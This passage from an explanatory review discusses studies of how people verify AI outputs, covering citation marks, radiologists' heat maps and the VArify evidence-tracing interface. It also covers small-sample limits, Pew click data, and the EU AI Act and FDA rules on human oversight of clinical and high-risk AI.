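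Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. The researchers worry that these checks may never happen. Another participant checked one quotation, found its two halves in separate sentences of the paper, and accepted the next two quotations unchecked. A correct mark can therefore make people less careful about later ones.

Labels can also lead people to reject good evidence. One participant wanted to avoid systematic reviews and discarded a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it as one.

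The study probably missed many decisions not to check. Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that thinking aloud reveals mainly deliberate choices and does not capture most quick decisions to accept an answer.

### Radiologists who want marks they can switch off

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI software for chest X-rays for four years, along with 10 AI experts. Many of the radiologists wanted to form their own impression before turning on the heat map with a click. They also wanted the marked image to be the same size as the original so they could compare the two.

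Some of the radiologists' wishes conflict. One found it annoying to get a separate heat map for every tiny finding. Another wanted each coloured region to show which finding it belonged to, which is difficult when all the findings share one map. A single image with a short label on each region might satisfy both. Extra clicks are also a burden. The radiologists read about 31 chest X-rays a day, so one more click per image adds about 31 clicks a day.

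The experiments on the timing of marks gave mixed results on whether reading the image first helps. If the marks have a switch, people may rarely see them, as happened when Kunar made them optional. The interviews can't show what these radiologists do when they are busy.

Most interviewees thought doctors more often trust AI too little than too much. This is hard to reconcile with the American chest X-ray experiment, in which wrong advice badly misled physicians. Doctors may be more cautious with real patients, or they may not notice when they rely on the software too much.

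Each interviewee talked about systems they had used or built rather than a screen shown to everyone, so two people who asked for "confidence levels" may have had different displays in mind. One AI expert noted that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heat map is in the right place, which applies to all of these displays.

### Following an error back through the steps

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for answers that, like an agent's, depend on several steps. The system answers questions about food and health from a database of facts that software extracted from scientific papers. It rewrites the question, splits it into smaller ones, matches the names in them to database entries, retrieves the facts and writes an answer, and any of these steps can introduce a mistake.

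In a first study, five people used a plain version with a chat window and two tables of evidence. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors, such as sometimes matching a name to the wrong entry. Participants tended to read the answer first and then look for table rows that agreed with it. One accepted an answer after checking "a couple of strings of information".

The full version shows a summary of the evidence first, and the user has to tick a box to see the answer. Users can also correct an earlier step and run the later ones again. Six food scientists tried it in a test with no planted errors. One examined the evidence before looking at the answer, as the researchers had hoped. Another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box.

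One participant wondered why the system linked so few foods to heart disease. They traced the problem to an early step that had matched "heart disease" to "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. After a correction, the system retrieved more relevant evidence. The same participant doubted a database entry that listed curcumin, the yellow pigment in turmeric, as a component of blueberries. The entry's source described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries. An answer citing the entry would have matched it, so a reviewer could find the error only by checking the entry's own source.

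Both discoveries depended on what the participant already knew. Lee and colleagues point out that if a fact is missing from the retrieved evidence and the user doesn't know it either, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. They don't claim to have shown that VArify improves checking. The summary that appears before the answer is also generated by a model, so it could distort a reviewer's first impression just as an answer can.

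### Small samples, stated wishes and records of use

Small studies are good at finding common problems but bad at measuring how common they are. A fault that affects 10% of users has an 81% chance of appearing at least once among 16 people, and a 41% chance among five. Two of the 16 researchers followed links to missing or wrong pages, but even if the 16 had been a random sample, that result would fit a true rate anywhere from 2% to 38%.

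The click-to-inspect study had enough participants to estimate its usability score to within about two points either way. A larger sample would narrow that margin but would not show whether the clinicians would have noticed a false sentence.

Asking users what they want shows what they will tolerate, which is useful because radiologists won't use software that irritates them. But users can't ask for help with something they don't know they missed. A surgeon who never learns about the restart may give the interface a high score.

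Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems, because people aren't being watched by a researcher and don't have to predict their own behaviour. *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (Pew Research Center, 2025) examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a link in the AI summary on about 1% of visits to results pages that had one, a far lower rate than in Ding's experiment, where participants checked one answer in ten.

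A surgeon checking a summary would presumably click on sources more often than someone looking up a recipe. Click records don't show why people clicked or whether they needed to, since a person who already knows the answer can skip the source without harm. A hospital could learn more by adding a few known errors to practice summaries and recording surgeons' clicks and the errors they catch.

### What the law asks of these displays

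Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices and systems for hiring or credit decisions. They must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools as an aid, but it doesn't require citations or highlights. A system could therefore comply without them, and adding them wouldn't be enough for compliance if they made reviewers less critical.

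These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

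Under American law, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Another excludes software that analyses medical images, so a chest X-ray system doesn't qualify even if it marks its findings with boxes.

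The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The guidance recommends that makers explain in plain language how the software arrives at a recommendation and what data it uses, and that they point out relevant gaps in the patient's information. A link to the order of 3 March would help the surgeon review the basis for the warfarin sentence. But the legal condition concerns whether she can review it, not how often surgeons do.
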